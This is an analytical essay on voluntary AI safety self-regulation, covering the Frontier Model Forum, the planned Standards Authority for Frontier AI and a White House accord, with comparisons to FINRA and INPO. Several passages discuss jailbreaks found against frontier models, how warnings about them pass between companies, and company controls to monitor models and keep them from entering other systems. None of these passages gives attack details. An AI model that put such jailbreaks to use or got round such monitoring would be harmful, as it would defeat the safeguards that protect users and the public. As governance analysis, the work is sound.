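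The council followed an earlier attempt of this kind. In June 2025, eight companies that build AI into their products, including Salesforce, Docusign and Box, formed the AI Integrators Council to inform new policy, as Axios (2025) reported. Separately, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, was expanding a group called the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, and the outreach had included more than 40 companies, according to CNA's *Exclusive-JPMorgan CEO Dimon leads new cross-industry effort to tackle AI risks*. That group is meant to share information about AI risks and work on them with the government.

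The Deployer Council's seven founders, all large companies, shaped its agenda. They want better information, and they also want to persuade a sceptical public of AI's benefits. A small manufacturer might care more about the price of a model, and a union might object to how an employer uses it.

### Founders, expertise or the severity of the risk

An initiative's agenda might reflect how severe the risks are and what its members know, rather than its founders' interests. On this view, the FMF works on biological and cyber threats because they are severe and its members understand the models that might contribute to them. A biological attack could kill a great many people, and the FMF says it draws on its members' technical knowledge.

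The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives this explanation some independent support, because it also covers biological and cyber misuse. About 100 experts wrote it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Many of them had no connection to the FMF, so its members' interests can't be the only reason to study these threats. The report also discusses jobs, privacy and the concentration of the AI market in a few companies. The FMF has no workstreams on these subjects, perhaps because they are awkward for its members or because other organisations are better placed to study them.

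An observation helps to separate two explanations only if one of them makes it more likely than the other does. In terms of odds:

odds after the observation = odds before × P(observation | founder influence) ÷ P(observation | severity and expertise)

Suppose the FMF would have a 90 per cent chance of working on biological threats under either explanation. The ratio is then 1, so an observer learns nothing about which explanation is right from the fact that the FMF does this work. Now suppose the chance that members would use the FMF against copying is 60 per cent if founder influence is the explanation, but only 10 per cent if severity and expertise are. The ratio is 6, and an observer who began with even odds should favour founder influence by 6 to 1. These figures are illustrative. Someone who considers unsafeguarded copies a grave danger would raise the 10 per cent figure and learn much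 less. The calculation also treats the explanations as alternatives, although both could be partly true.

The responses to the Hugging Face break-in are a better comparison because every group was reacting to the same event. Its severity alone can't explain why the alliance promoted open tools while the closed-model developers planned evaluations. Differences in expertise might explain this, since the alliance includes many security companies.

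Microsoft belongs to both the FMF and the alliance. It supported the FMF's severity scale for jailbreaks and gave the alliance open tools for testing agents. Because Microsoft could draw on the same staff for both, this difference suggests that an initiative's founding purpose, as well as its members' expertise, influences its agenda. The evidence would be stronger if the same Microsoft team took part in both.

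Rejected proposals would be even more informative. Suppose a forum receives 20 proposals that its members could carry out and that independent experts rate as equally important. Ten would cost the members money or restrict their products, and the other ten would do neither. If the board accepts only two from the first group but eight from the second, neither the importance of the proposals nor the members' ability to carry them out explains the difference. A forum could collect this evidence by having the experts rate each proposal before the board discusses it and by recording the reason for each rejection. The record would still omit ideas that people didn't propose because they expected the board to reject them.

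Early drafts can connect a founder to a particular choice. Asianet Newsable, citing Semafor and Politico, reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta helped draft the White House Accord and circulated it among technology leaders. The signed text contained no penalties and no deadline, which fits both his view that each company should answer for its own products and President Trump's preference for self-regulation. The lack of penalties would suggest Zuckerberg's influence if his first draft already omitted them, or the White House's if officials removed them.

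## Choosing how tightly to bind members together

Besides agreeing on an agenda, organisers have to decide which choices each company keeps for itself. Members might exchange views and then act as they please, or they might give a joint body the power to stop any member from releasing a model. Organisation theorists call the strength of such connections coupling, and in most AI safety initiatives it is loose.

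### Loose coupling, tight coupling and decoupling

In *Educational Organizations as Loosely Coupled Systems* (1976), Karl Weick tried to explain how schools hold together even though principals seldom control what teachers do in class. He wrote that a counsellor's office and a principal's office respond to each other, but each keeps its own identity, and one may affect the other only weakly or slowly. Douglas Orton and Weick made the idea more exact in *Loosely Coupled Systems* (1990) by asking separately whether the parts of a system are distinct and whether they respond to one another.

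| | Parts respond to one another | Parts do not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Parts are distinct | Loosely coupled | Decoupled |
| Parts are not distinct | Tightly coupled | Not really a system |

Organisers can make members more responsive without making them less distinct, so considering the two separately is useful. For example, a forum could require every member to answer a warning within a week but let each choose its own remedy.

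The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is loosely coupled. Its members share warnings and methods, but each writes its own safety policy.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are more tightly coupled to Anthropic when they sell its models through their cloud platforms. In June 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its model Fable 5, which also cut off access through the three platforms. When the government lifted the controls two weeks later, the platforms still had to restore access, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

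In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan used decoupling in a slightly different sense, to mean a gap between what an organisation formally adopts and what it does. They observed that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, then keep daily work separate from them. In a safety initiative the two meanings tend to apply together, since a company that ignores a joint promise is also failing to respond to the other members.

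The Bletchley pledge on testing before release is a possible example of decoupling, because three of the four developers were slow to give Britain's AI Safety Institute access. The delay was decoupling if they never meant to change how they released models, but a slow negotiation over the terms of access would have looked the same from outside.

### Benefits and costs of loose coupling

A loosely coupled member can adapt its safeguards to its own products. A developer that lets others download its model has to build in protection before release, while one that keeps its model closed can add a filter months later, so a single rule might suit neither. Loose coupling also makes it easier to recruit companies, because they give up little by joining. Members that decide separately also run less risk under competition law.

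Loose coupling can also keep failures local. If every developer used the same filter, one jailbreak could get past the safeguards on all their models. But Weick thought the failed part may be hard to repair in a loosely coupled system.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates both points. Its testers ran the same attacks on four frontier models and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest models and none against the two strongest. Separate safeguards evidently protected the stronger models from their competitors' failures. But an attacker can choose the weakest model, so the harm isn't limited to the company whose safeguards failed.

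Joint action is slow when every member must agree to it. In July 2023, the FMF's founders gave it the task of setting up information sharing, and its members signed an agreement 20 months later, in March 2025. Responsibility is also hard to assign. If one member reports a jailbreak and criminals later use it on another member's model, the FMF could say that it only promised to pass on the warning, and the second company could say that acting on it was optional.

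### The FMF's board, staff and money

The FMF's members control it closely. According to its tax filing for July 2023 to June 2024, which Siviq has republished, each voting member may appoint one director, and voting members have "the exclusive right to appoint members". This could mean that existing members decide which companies may join, although the phrase answers a question on the tax form about appointments to the board.

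The Frontier Model Forum's 2024–2025 annual report lists six company directors, four of whom work in policy or public affairs. The four include Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. Microsoft's representative is its chief responsible AI officer, and Amazon's is a director of AI and machine learning in its cloud business. These directors can probably speak for their companies to governments, but none of their titles suggests that they directly control when a model is released. A director who agreed to delay releases would probably need approval from someone more senior.

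In the year of the tax filing, company directors averaged about one hour a week on the FMF. The filing lists four of the five voting directors as independent. On a US tax form, "independent" broadly means that a director has no significant financial ties to the non-profit itself, so an employee of a member company can qualify.

Chris Meserole, the executive director, came from the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington (Reuters, 2023). He started in October 2023, and the FMF hired its second employee in March 2024. He doesn't work for a member company, but a board of members' representatives oversees him.

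Almost all of the FMF's $2 million revenue in its 2024 financial year came from membership dues, or about $500,000 from each of the four founders. A year later, the six members paid an estimated average of the same amount, which suggests a flat fee.

The FMF spent only about $1 million in 2024 and saved most of the rest. Legal fees came to about $202,000, a fifth of its spending, which gives some idea of what it costs rivals to cooperate safely. A body of this size can hold meetings, write guidance and run a secure channel for sharing information, but it could hardly test six companies' models on its own.

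The founders also promised outsiders a role. In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) still said on its website that a "global advisory board", with leaders from academia and civil society, would inform its work. By September 2026 it had removed that sentence from the page. There is no known announcement of the board's members, so the FMF probably never formed it. The FMF may have consulted outsiders in other ways, and its working group on biological risk included external experts. But those experts advise on technical questions, whereas the founders wanted the board to help guide the FMF's strategy and priorities.

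### What members agreed to share

Before its members signed an information-sharing agreement, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) tried out sharing with material they had already published. It helped alert researchers at other member companies to jailbreaks Anthropic had disclosed and to OpenAI's threat reports. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes these early briefings and sets out what members may now share.

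The agreement covers information about weaknesses in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. For example, a member could report an attempt to corrupt a model's training data, or signs that a model can act on its own in dangerous ways. Only member companies receive this information, through a confidential channel that the FMF designed to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. The FMF has published few details of how the channel works.

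The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, such as improving safety tests and fixing weaknesses in a company's own systems. One of the nine allows members to generate artificial training data from what they learn, provided the data addresses a known safety gap.

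The threats category includes unauthorised access to models, which may explain how three members could use the FMF to combat copying of their models. But protecting revenue isn't a permitted use, so the companies would presumably have to justify that work on security grounds.

Sharing remains voluntary, and nothing in the FMF's description requires a recipient to act. One reason, according to the FMF's brief, is that companies will share less if they fear that a warning could bring a penalty or help a competitor. The FMF therefore wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from the formal reports that companies must make to authorities after serious incidents. It also warns against rules that would require companies to report just because they take part in a sharing scheme.

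This is a good argument for keeping near misses confidential, since companies could otherwise hide them. It is much weaker for serious incidents, because the people affected need to know even if the company would rather not tell them. The FMF accepts that formal reporting has its own purpose, but the FMF's channel can't provide the public accountability that formal reports allow.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that its members had shared security weaknesses, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. It planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

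The update doesn't state how many warnings members sent, which companies sent them or how many led to repairs. In May the FMF added that sharing had produced "concrete safety and security improvements" across its members. That is encouraging, but outsiders can't tell whether the contributions came from all six companies or mostly from one or two.

### From one company's discovery to another's repair

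Suppose a tester at Company A finds a series of prompts that makes its model write working malware and also works on Company B's model. The table shows how a warning about the prompts would move through a voluntary channel like the FMF's, though the FMF's own procedure may differ in detail.

| Step | What happens | Where a member may decline |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A's tester confirms that the jailbreak works and tells A's security team | This step is internal to A |
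| Decision to share | A decides whether the finding belongs in the channel | A may consider it too minor or too sensitive |
| Disclosure | A describes the jailbreak to the other members | A may wait, or leave out the exact prompts |
| Testing | B's staff read the warning and try the prompts on B's model | B may leave the warning untested |
| Repair | B finds that the jailbreak works and designs a fix | B may delay, or accept the risk |
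| Feedback | B tells the other members what it learned | B may keep the result to itself |

For A's discovery to lead B to repair its model, A must share the finding and give enough detail, and B must test its model and fix it. If each of these four steps has an 80 per cent chance of going well, independently of the others, the chance that B repairs its model is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent.

Now suppose five other companies have the same weakness. The next table shows how two possible duties would change the result.

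| Rule | At least one of the five repairs its model | All five repair their models |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is voluntary | 64% | 7% |
| A must share the finding in full | 99% | 11% |
| Recipients must test their models | 64% | 21% |
| Both duties apply | More than 99% | 33% |

A duty to share makes it nearly certain that at least one company acts, but a duty to test makes it more likely that all five do, because it removes one uncertain decision at each company. Organisers worried about attackers who look for the weakest model should therefore pay as much attention to how companies respond to reports as to what they disclose. The percentages are invented, and real decisions wouldn't be independent, because a severe jailbreak would alarm everyone.

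Members of an initiative may also take their warnings outside it. Amazon's researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. Both companies had signed the FMF's agreement, which covers jailbreaks. According to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, Amazon raised its concerns with senior US officials, and the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the model a day later. One source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. It isn't known whether Amazon also used the FMF's channel.

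Anthropic and the government then spent two weeks investigating. The Decoder reported that many less capable models could find the same software flaws, so other developers had reason to examine the finding too. Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also rejected harmless programming requests more often. Given this side effect, a company might reasonably choose a different fix, or leave a minor jailbreak unfixed.

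A rule requiring members to warn the affected developer promptly might have given Anthropic more time to respond. The rule should still let members go to the government as well, since a developer has an interest in playing down a flaw in its own model.

### Shared frameworks, separate thresholds

Every member of the Frontier Model Forum has published a frontier AI framework that treats advanced cyberattacks as a key risk, according to the forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Under these frameworks, a company identifies a danger, chooses the level of capability that would make it serious, and tests whether a model has reached that level. If it has, and the model could enable serious harm, the company adds safeguards.

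METR, which tests advanced models, published a template for such a framework, written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer (METR, 2025). It gives sample wording for some passages and leaves placeholders in others, so two companies could fill it in quite differently and still produce documents that look alike.

Two companies could even choose the same threshold and reach opposite decisions because they use different baselines. Suppose people with little training can complete 30 of 100 hacking exercises with a search engine, 45 with last year's best AI model and 55 with a new one. Companies A and B both promise extra safeguards if a model raises that number by at least 20. A compares the new model with the search engine, finds a gain of 25 and adds safeguards, while B compares it with last year's model, finds a gain of 10 and adds none.

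If each later model adds another 10 points, B will never reach its threshold. After two more releases, B would have followed its framework every time, but users could complete 75 exercises, 45 more than with a search engine.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) treats the choice of baseline as an open problem that common industry practice might help solve. A baseline that changes over time makes sense for some purposes, such as rating jailbreaks. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. Help finding it would have been serious then, but security scanners can detect it now.

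If a developer counts competitors' models as help that attackers already have, a careless release by one competitor moves the baseline and gives that developer a reason to add fewer safeguards. Companies that set their thresholds separately may therefore influence each other more than they appear to.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has tried to bring its members closer to agreement on biological risk. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) draws on discussions among its members and other biosafety experts. The FMF describes the result as an emerging consensus on a core threshold at which a model "may require" further tests or stronger safeguards. That wording leaves each company to decide whether to take those steps.

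Different thresholds are sometimes justified. A company that gives a model only to verified security professionals could reasonably be more permissive than a company that offers it to the public. But it should be able to explain the difference by pointing to its users or safeguards.

### Signs that members have stopped responding

A framework may never have delayed a release because the company's models stayed below its thresholds, so a lack of delays doesn't prove decoupling. It is stronger evidence if a company's model crosses a threshold and the company doesn't add the promised safeguards, or if the company runs its tests only after release. It is also suspicious when a company repeatedly raises a threshold just before a new model would reach it. New evidence can justify a higher threshold, but the company should be able to publish that evidence.

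Organisers of an information exchange can check who sends warnings and what recipients do with them. If one company sends nearly all the warnings, the others may be barely participating, or they may have found fewer problems to report. If recipients never test their models after a warning, the exchange is only circulating messages.

Who attends is another clue to whether membership changes what companies do. The FMF's agreement is meant to connect the teams that build technical defences. If those teams left the work to policy staff, the companies could remain members in good standing while little changed inside them. Some evidence suggests that technical teams are still involved. When the FMF released its severity scale for jailbreaks, a vice-president of security commented for Amazon's cloud division, and Anthropic thanked security experts from across the member companies.

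The missing advisory board is a milder warning sign. The FMF never claimed that the board was operating, but it left the promise of a board on its website after the original deadline and later removed it. A public explanation would have let outsiders judge whether the plan had become unnecessary or merely inconvenient.

### Ways to tighten the connection

Deadlines are probably the least demanding way to make members more responsive. A forum could give recipients ten working days to reply that they have fixed a weakness, are not affected or have not tested for it. Members would still choose their own repairs, but the forum would notice if they ignored a warning. The FMF warns in its May brief that reporting deadlines can produce unreliable accounts if they require a company to explain an incident before it has found the cause. A forum can avoid this by asking for a brief first answer and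 allowing more time for the full analysis.

Someone has to record the replies and pursue the missing ones, and members may not trust a competitor to do it. A neutral secretariat could do this, and could also remove the name of the company that reported a weakness before passing the warning on. It would need enough money to survive a dispute with a member. The FMF's savings at the end of June 2024 would have covered about 11 months of spending at that year's rate, and its members' three-year commitments give it further protection. But money alone won't make the staff neutral if the member companies can dismiss the executive director at will.

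Outside board seats would address that problem more directly if they carried votes. If three outsiders joined a board of six company directors, the companies could still outvote them by agreeing with one another, but the outsiders could win five to four with the support of two companies. The outsiders would also need to see the information the board uses to make decisions, so a forum that handles dangerous findings would have to vet them. Too many government appointees could bring back the overbearing public leadership that Asplund and colleagues feared.

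Shared tests would make differences between members easier to see. If Companies A and B had to publish results from the same hacking exercises against the same baseline, B could keep its more permissive threshold but would have to defend it. But a blind spot in a shared test would affect every member, and companies might train their models to pass the test. Private questions that change regularly would reduce both problems, and each company could still run its own tests.

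The Frontier Model Forum's jailbreak scale is a step towards shared tests, but it doesn't require a company to do anything about a high rating. The Forum published supportive statements from five of its six members. It published none from Meta, but that doesn't show that Meta objected.

Every new duty gives a reluctant company another reason to stay out. Organisers can limit this effect by reserving the strictest duties for the most dangerous findings. For example, a forum might require members to respond to a critical jailbreak within two days and a serious one within ten, but not require any response to a minor one.

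## Monitoring members, penalising them and letting them leave

A forum that gives members two days to answer a warning has to notice when an answer is late and decide how to respond. It could ask the company for an explanation, expel it, or do something in between. Stronger measures need more staff, more access to members' systems and, for the strongest, legal power that voluntary AI safety initiatives don't have.

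### Six steps of enforcement

| Step | What happens | Staff needed | Access needed | Legal power needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Each member states whether it followed the rules | One or two people to collect and compare the statements | Whatever the member chooses to disclose | None |
| Peer review | Experts from other members inspect the company's practices | A permanent team to train and lead the visitors | Interviews and internal documents | A confidentiality agreement that also satisfies competition law |
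| Outside audit | An independent organisation tests whether the safeguards work | Skilled auditors, and someone to check their qualifications | Models before release, activity logs and employees | A contract that guarantees access |
| Publication of breaches | The body names the member and describes what it did | Investigators and lawyers | Enough evidence to defend the finding in public | Members' advance consent to publication |
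| Fine | The member pays for the breach | A panel to hear the case | Evidence of how serious the breach was | A contract or law that makes the fine collectable |
| Expulsion | The member loses its place | A panel that can decide without the accused company | The full record of the case | A rule in the charter and a fair hearing; a law, if expulsion is meant to stop the company trading |

Self-reporting takes little effort, but a company that admits its failures looks worse than one that hides them or never searches for them. Peer reviewers find more because engineers from other laboratories know where problems usually occur, but they may be lenient with a company that will inspect their own employer next year.

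An outside auditor avoids that bargain but has a different reason to be lenient if the company being audited chooses and pays it. An initiative can reduce this problem by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from members' fees. The published admission criteria of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) don't give it a right to audit members or a procedure for penalising them.

### What a member can lose

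A company can quit a voluntary body instead of accepting a penalty, so the body can't rely on any penalty larger than what the company would lose by leaving.

Suppose a developer would earn an extra $100 million by releasing a model before finishing the required tests, and the initiative has a 25 per cent chance of finding out. Only a fine above $400 million would deter the developer. But if membership is worth $20 million to the developer, it would leave rather than pay a larger fine. The expected penalty is therefore at most $5 million, a twentieth of what the developer would gain by releasing early.

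The body could ask each member for a deposit of $50 million and keep the money after a serious breach. A company that was certain to be caught would then lose $70 million in total, which is still less than it would gain from the breach. The same deposit could easily deter a less profitable breach, such as failing to file a report. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a voluntary body can enforce routine duties much more easily than a duty to hold back a valuable product.

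Expulsion also hurts the body that orders it. If the FMF expelled one of its six members, it would lose about a sixth of its fees and all of that company's warnings. The expelled developer could keep releasing models, perhaps with fewer checks.

### How FINRA compels membership

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) doesn't have this problem, because American brokers can't easily operate without being members. The Securities Exchange Act requires firms that deal in securities with the public to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. With narrow exceptions, they must also join a registered securities association, and FINRA is the only one for ordinary brokers. A firm that FINRA expels generally has to leave the business.

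FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and about 4,000 employees. It can demand documents and testimony from members, fine them, and bar individuals from the industry. Refusing to answer is an offence under its rules.

The SEC oversees FINRA. It approves most changes to FINRA's rules after inviting public comment, inspects its work, and hears appeals from firms that FINRA punishes. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, since expulsion would put the firm out of business. A private AI body with similar power over its members would probably need a public agency to review its decisions.

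Oversight by the SEC did not always make FINRA's predecessor diligent. In 1996 the SEC found that it had failed to act on evidence that Nasdaq dealers were coordinating the prices they quoted. But the SEC could discover the failure and order reforms, and nobody would have that authority over a private AI body.

### Peer review, insurance and a regulator at INPO

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Membership is voluntary, but every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs. Teams of INPO staff and employees from other operators inspect each plant about every two years and give it a confidential rating. INPO then shows the ratings to a meeting of the companies' chief executives, where those who run bad plants have to face their peers.

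Joseph Rees took the title of his 1994 study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, from the nuclear industry's belief that one more serious accident could ruin every operator. AI developers have a similar reason to worry about each other's failures, but they compete much more directly. In INPO's early years most electricity companies had a regional monopoly, so an operator could teach another to run its reactor safely without losing customers.

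The industry's insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the operators own, also requires its policyholders to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Because federal rules require reactor owners to carry property insurance, a company that left INPO would have difficulty keeping its reactors running.

Even so, peer pressure sometimes failed until a regulator acted. According to Rees, INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a severe assessment, and the company's most senior executives left. The shutdown gave the board a reason to listen, and INPO's detailed knowledge of the plant made its assessment hard to dismiss.

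The table compares both bodies with the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

| Feature | FINRA | INPO | SAFA, as reported | The Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to belong | Federal law | Insurance and pressure from other operators | None in law | Political pressure |
| Who inspects | FINRA's own examiners | INPO staff and other operators | Undecided | An auditor that each company hires |
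| Worst penalty | Expulsion from the industry | Bad ratings, costlier insurance and possible loss of cover | Not settled | None |
| Public authority behind it | The SEC | The NRC | None planned | Officials who follow up, without new legal powers |

### What is known about SAFA

Companies and their executives have confirmed only the outline of SAFA. On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). He left open whether it should be a public-private partnership or an industry body, according to Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ* (2026). He expected most of the money to come from industry, since large-scale testing needs expensive computing and specialists. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working on the idea with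 Anthropic and Google, The Straits Times reported.

Unnamed people told The Information the remaining details: the tentative name, the plan to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and the decision to go ahead without government oversight. Stan repeated the report but had not verified it independently.

In 李's account of these sources, SAFA would support outside tests of models before release and write rules for reporting incidents. It would also certify auditors and turn the laboratories' earlier promises into specific standards. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted it had enough resources.

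The same sources named several people whom the group had discussed for chief executive, chair or scientific adviser:

- Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026
- Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden
- Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor
- Beth Barnes, who heads the testing organisation METR
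- Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation and an adviser to the government's testing centre

The group had not yet approached some of them and may since have dropped others. Prothom Alo reports that the companies had contacted Krishnan and Prabhakar. Christiano sits on the board of the foundation that controls one of the companies SAFA would assess, which shows why SAFA would need rules on conflicts of interest.

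According to 李, the draft White House order that would have given the government a role stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. SAFA therefore lacks a public regulator at least partly because two companies outside it objected to one. It would start without the two features that make FINRA's penalties effective: compulsory membership and an agency that can correct the self-regulator.

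By early December 2026 there was no known announcement of SAFA's launch, charter or chief executive. A launch by the end of the year was still possible, but the companies had not publicly committed to that date.

### What the Accord requires, and by when

The Accord is a single page, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) summarises its four layers of control. First, a company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevents them from entering other systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company acts on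 them.

Each company may choose its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord neither creates a common auditor nor prescribes a testing method. Two auditors could therefore approve quite different safeguards. The signatories promised to meet regularly and agree on standards, which might narrow the difference, but Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns.

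In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official compares the pact with the agreements he used to negotiate at CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States for security risks. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. He objects that the pact's signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. He finds the firmer word "will" only in the promise to meet.

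That reading is slightly too harsh. The text also says that each company is "committed to doing this", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But the signed text contained no dates, which makes it hard to show that a company has broken the commitment.

The White House announced some on 3 December 2026, after its officials met the six companies. The table combines wording quoted by CNA with wording from *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), published by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

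| Step | Date | Strength of the promise | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" | The auditor's name, if the company discloses it |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" | Whether the announcement appears, and how specific it is |
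| Have minimum internal standards for controls in place | 31 January 2027 | The companies "committed" | The standards, if the company publishes them |
| Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Each company "will aim" to do so | Little, unless the company reports on the meeting |

A company could meet every deadline and still have work to do before it controls its models. It must announce a plan for technical controls by the end of December, but it can decide when to introduce them. An auditor hired on 31 December would have only a month to examine anything before the board committee meets.

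The Accord prescribes no consequence for a company that misses a date. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", while Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Officials can ask the company for an explanation or criticise it in public, and a president who takes a personal interest may be able to embarrass it. But the administration helped create the Accord, so it has its own reasons to describe a delay as progress.

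Existing law might allow penalties in some cases. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and Baker Botts reports that the agency was already investigating several AI developers over possibly unfair or deceptive practices. If a company told its customers that an auditor had checked its models when none had, the FTC would have a fairly clear case. A missed date alone would be weaker evidence, because the White House announced the dates and the FTC would have to show what the company itself had told consumers.

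Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, calls the voluntary commitments "laughably toothless" in WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026). She argues that laws against hacking, deception and defective products already apply to AI companies, but doubts that the current administration will pursue executives who have lunch with the president. Her argument suggests that the Accord's signatories face more legal risk than its text implies, though enforcement may not come soon.

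### When a member relaxes its own policy

Most initiatives let each member write its own safety policy, so a company can weaken its policy and remain a member in good standing. Weakening a policy can matter more than resigning, because outsiders are less likely to notice it.

Anthropic made such a change on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect. In the original 2023 policy, the company had promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. Version 3.0 dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In place of the promise, the company introduced published safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks of its models.

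Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral promises made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company also said that one developer could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, such as protection against theft by a powerful state.

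Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, welcomed the emphasis on public reporting. But he warned in the same article that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. The policy newsletter *Transformer* titled its report *The end of voluntary pauses*.

Anthropic's reasoning is hard to dismiss for one company acting alone, but it causes a problem if every developer adopts it. Suppose three developers are within two months of each other, and each promises to pause only if it has a six-month lead. None of them has to pause, however dangerous their models become. Each company also judges its own lead, so a company that wants to avoid pausing has a reason to conclude that its lead is small. OpenAI had already added a related clause in April 2025 that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable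 ones.

Later events partly support Anthropic, because companies do sometimes stop without a binding promise. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026), the heads of the two companies called separately for tighter rules on 30 November 2026 and pointed to their own recent decisions to pause tests and releases. But these companies decided for themselves when to stop and resume, and several of the 2026 pauses followed break-ins.

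The revision probably had no effect on Anthropic's standing in the FMF, because the new policy still meets the FMF's loosely worded safety criteria. The policy is harder to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company can't reduce, though its thresholds arguably still satisfy that pledge. No body has the authority to decide, because the signatories never created one.

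An initiative can allow members to weaken their policies but make those changes more visible. It could require members to give 30 days' notice, publish the old and new wording side by side, and explain what evidence changed their minds. The secretariat could then record the change in a public register. A stricter rule would forbid members to weaken their commitments without the others' consent, but companies would respond by promising less in the first place. A common minimum, which all members must meet and any may exceed, gives them less reason to do so.

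### Letting members go

Some companies will leave anyway, and others will publicly decline to join. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD attended the White House meeting on the Accord but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. None of them is known to have suffered for it. The Accord has no procedure for withdrawal, so a company could stop taking part and leave its name on the list.

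A good exit rule discourages companies from leaving to escape an investigation, but still lets them leave if they disagree with the body's direction. It might require 90 days' notice and let the body finish any open case and publish the result. Former members should have to keep other companies' secrets. The body should still warn former members about dangerous weaknesses, since the public would bear much of the harm if it didn't.

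The body also needs to remove the departing company's name promptly and date the change. It should invite the company to publish its reasons, because outsiders would draw very different conclusions from an objection to weak enforcement than from an objection to the cost of complying.

### Self-regulation without a public regulator

The best argument for going ahead without a regulator is that governments are slow. In October 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed federal standards, continuous testing and independent audits, but senators had left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). Australia announced in November that it would create a regulator backed by "significant penalties". It gave no start date and had not yet decided which models the rules would cover, according to Piper Alderman's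 *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Meanwhile, an industry body could begin testing, with experts a government would struggle to hire.

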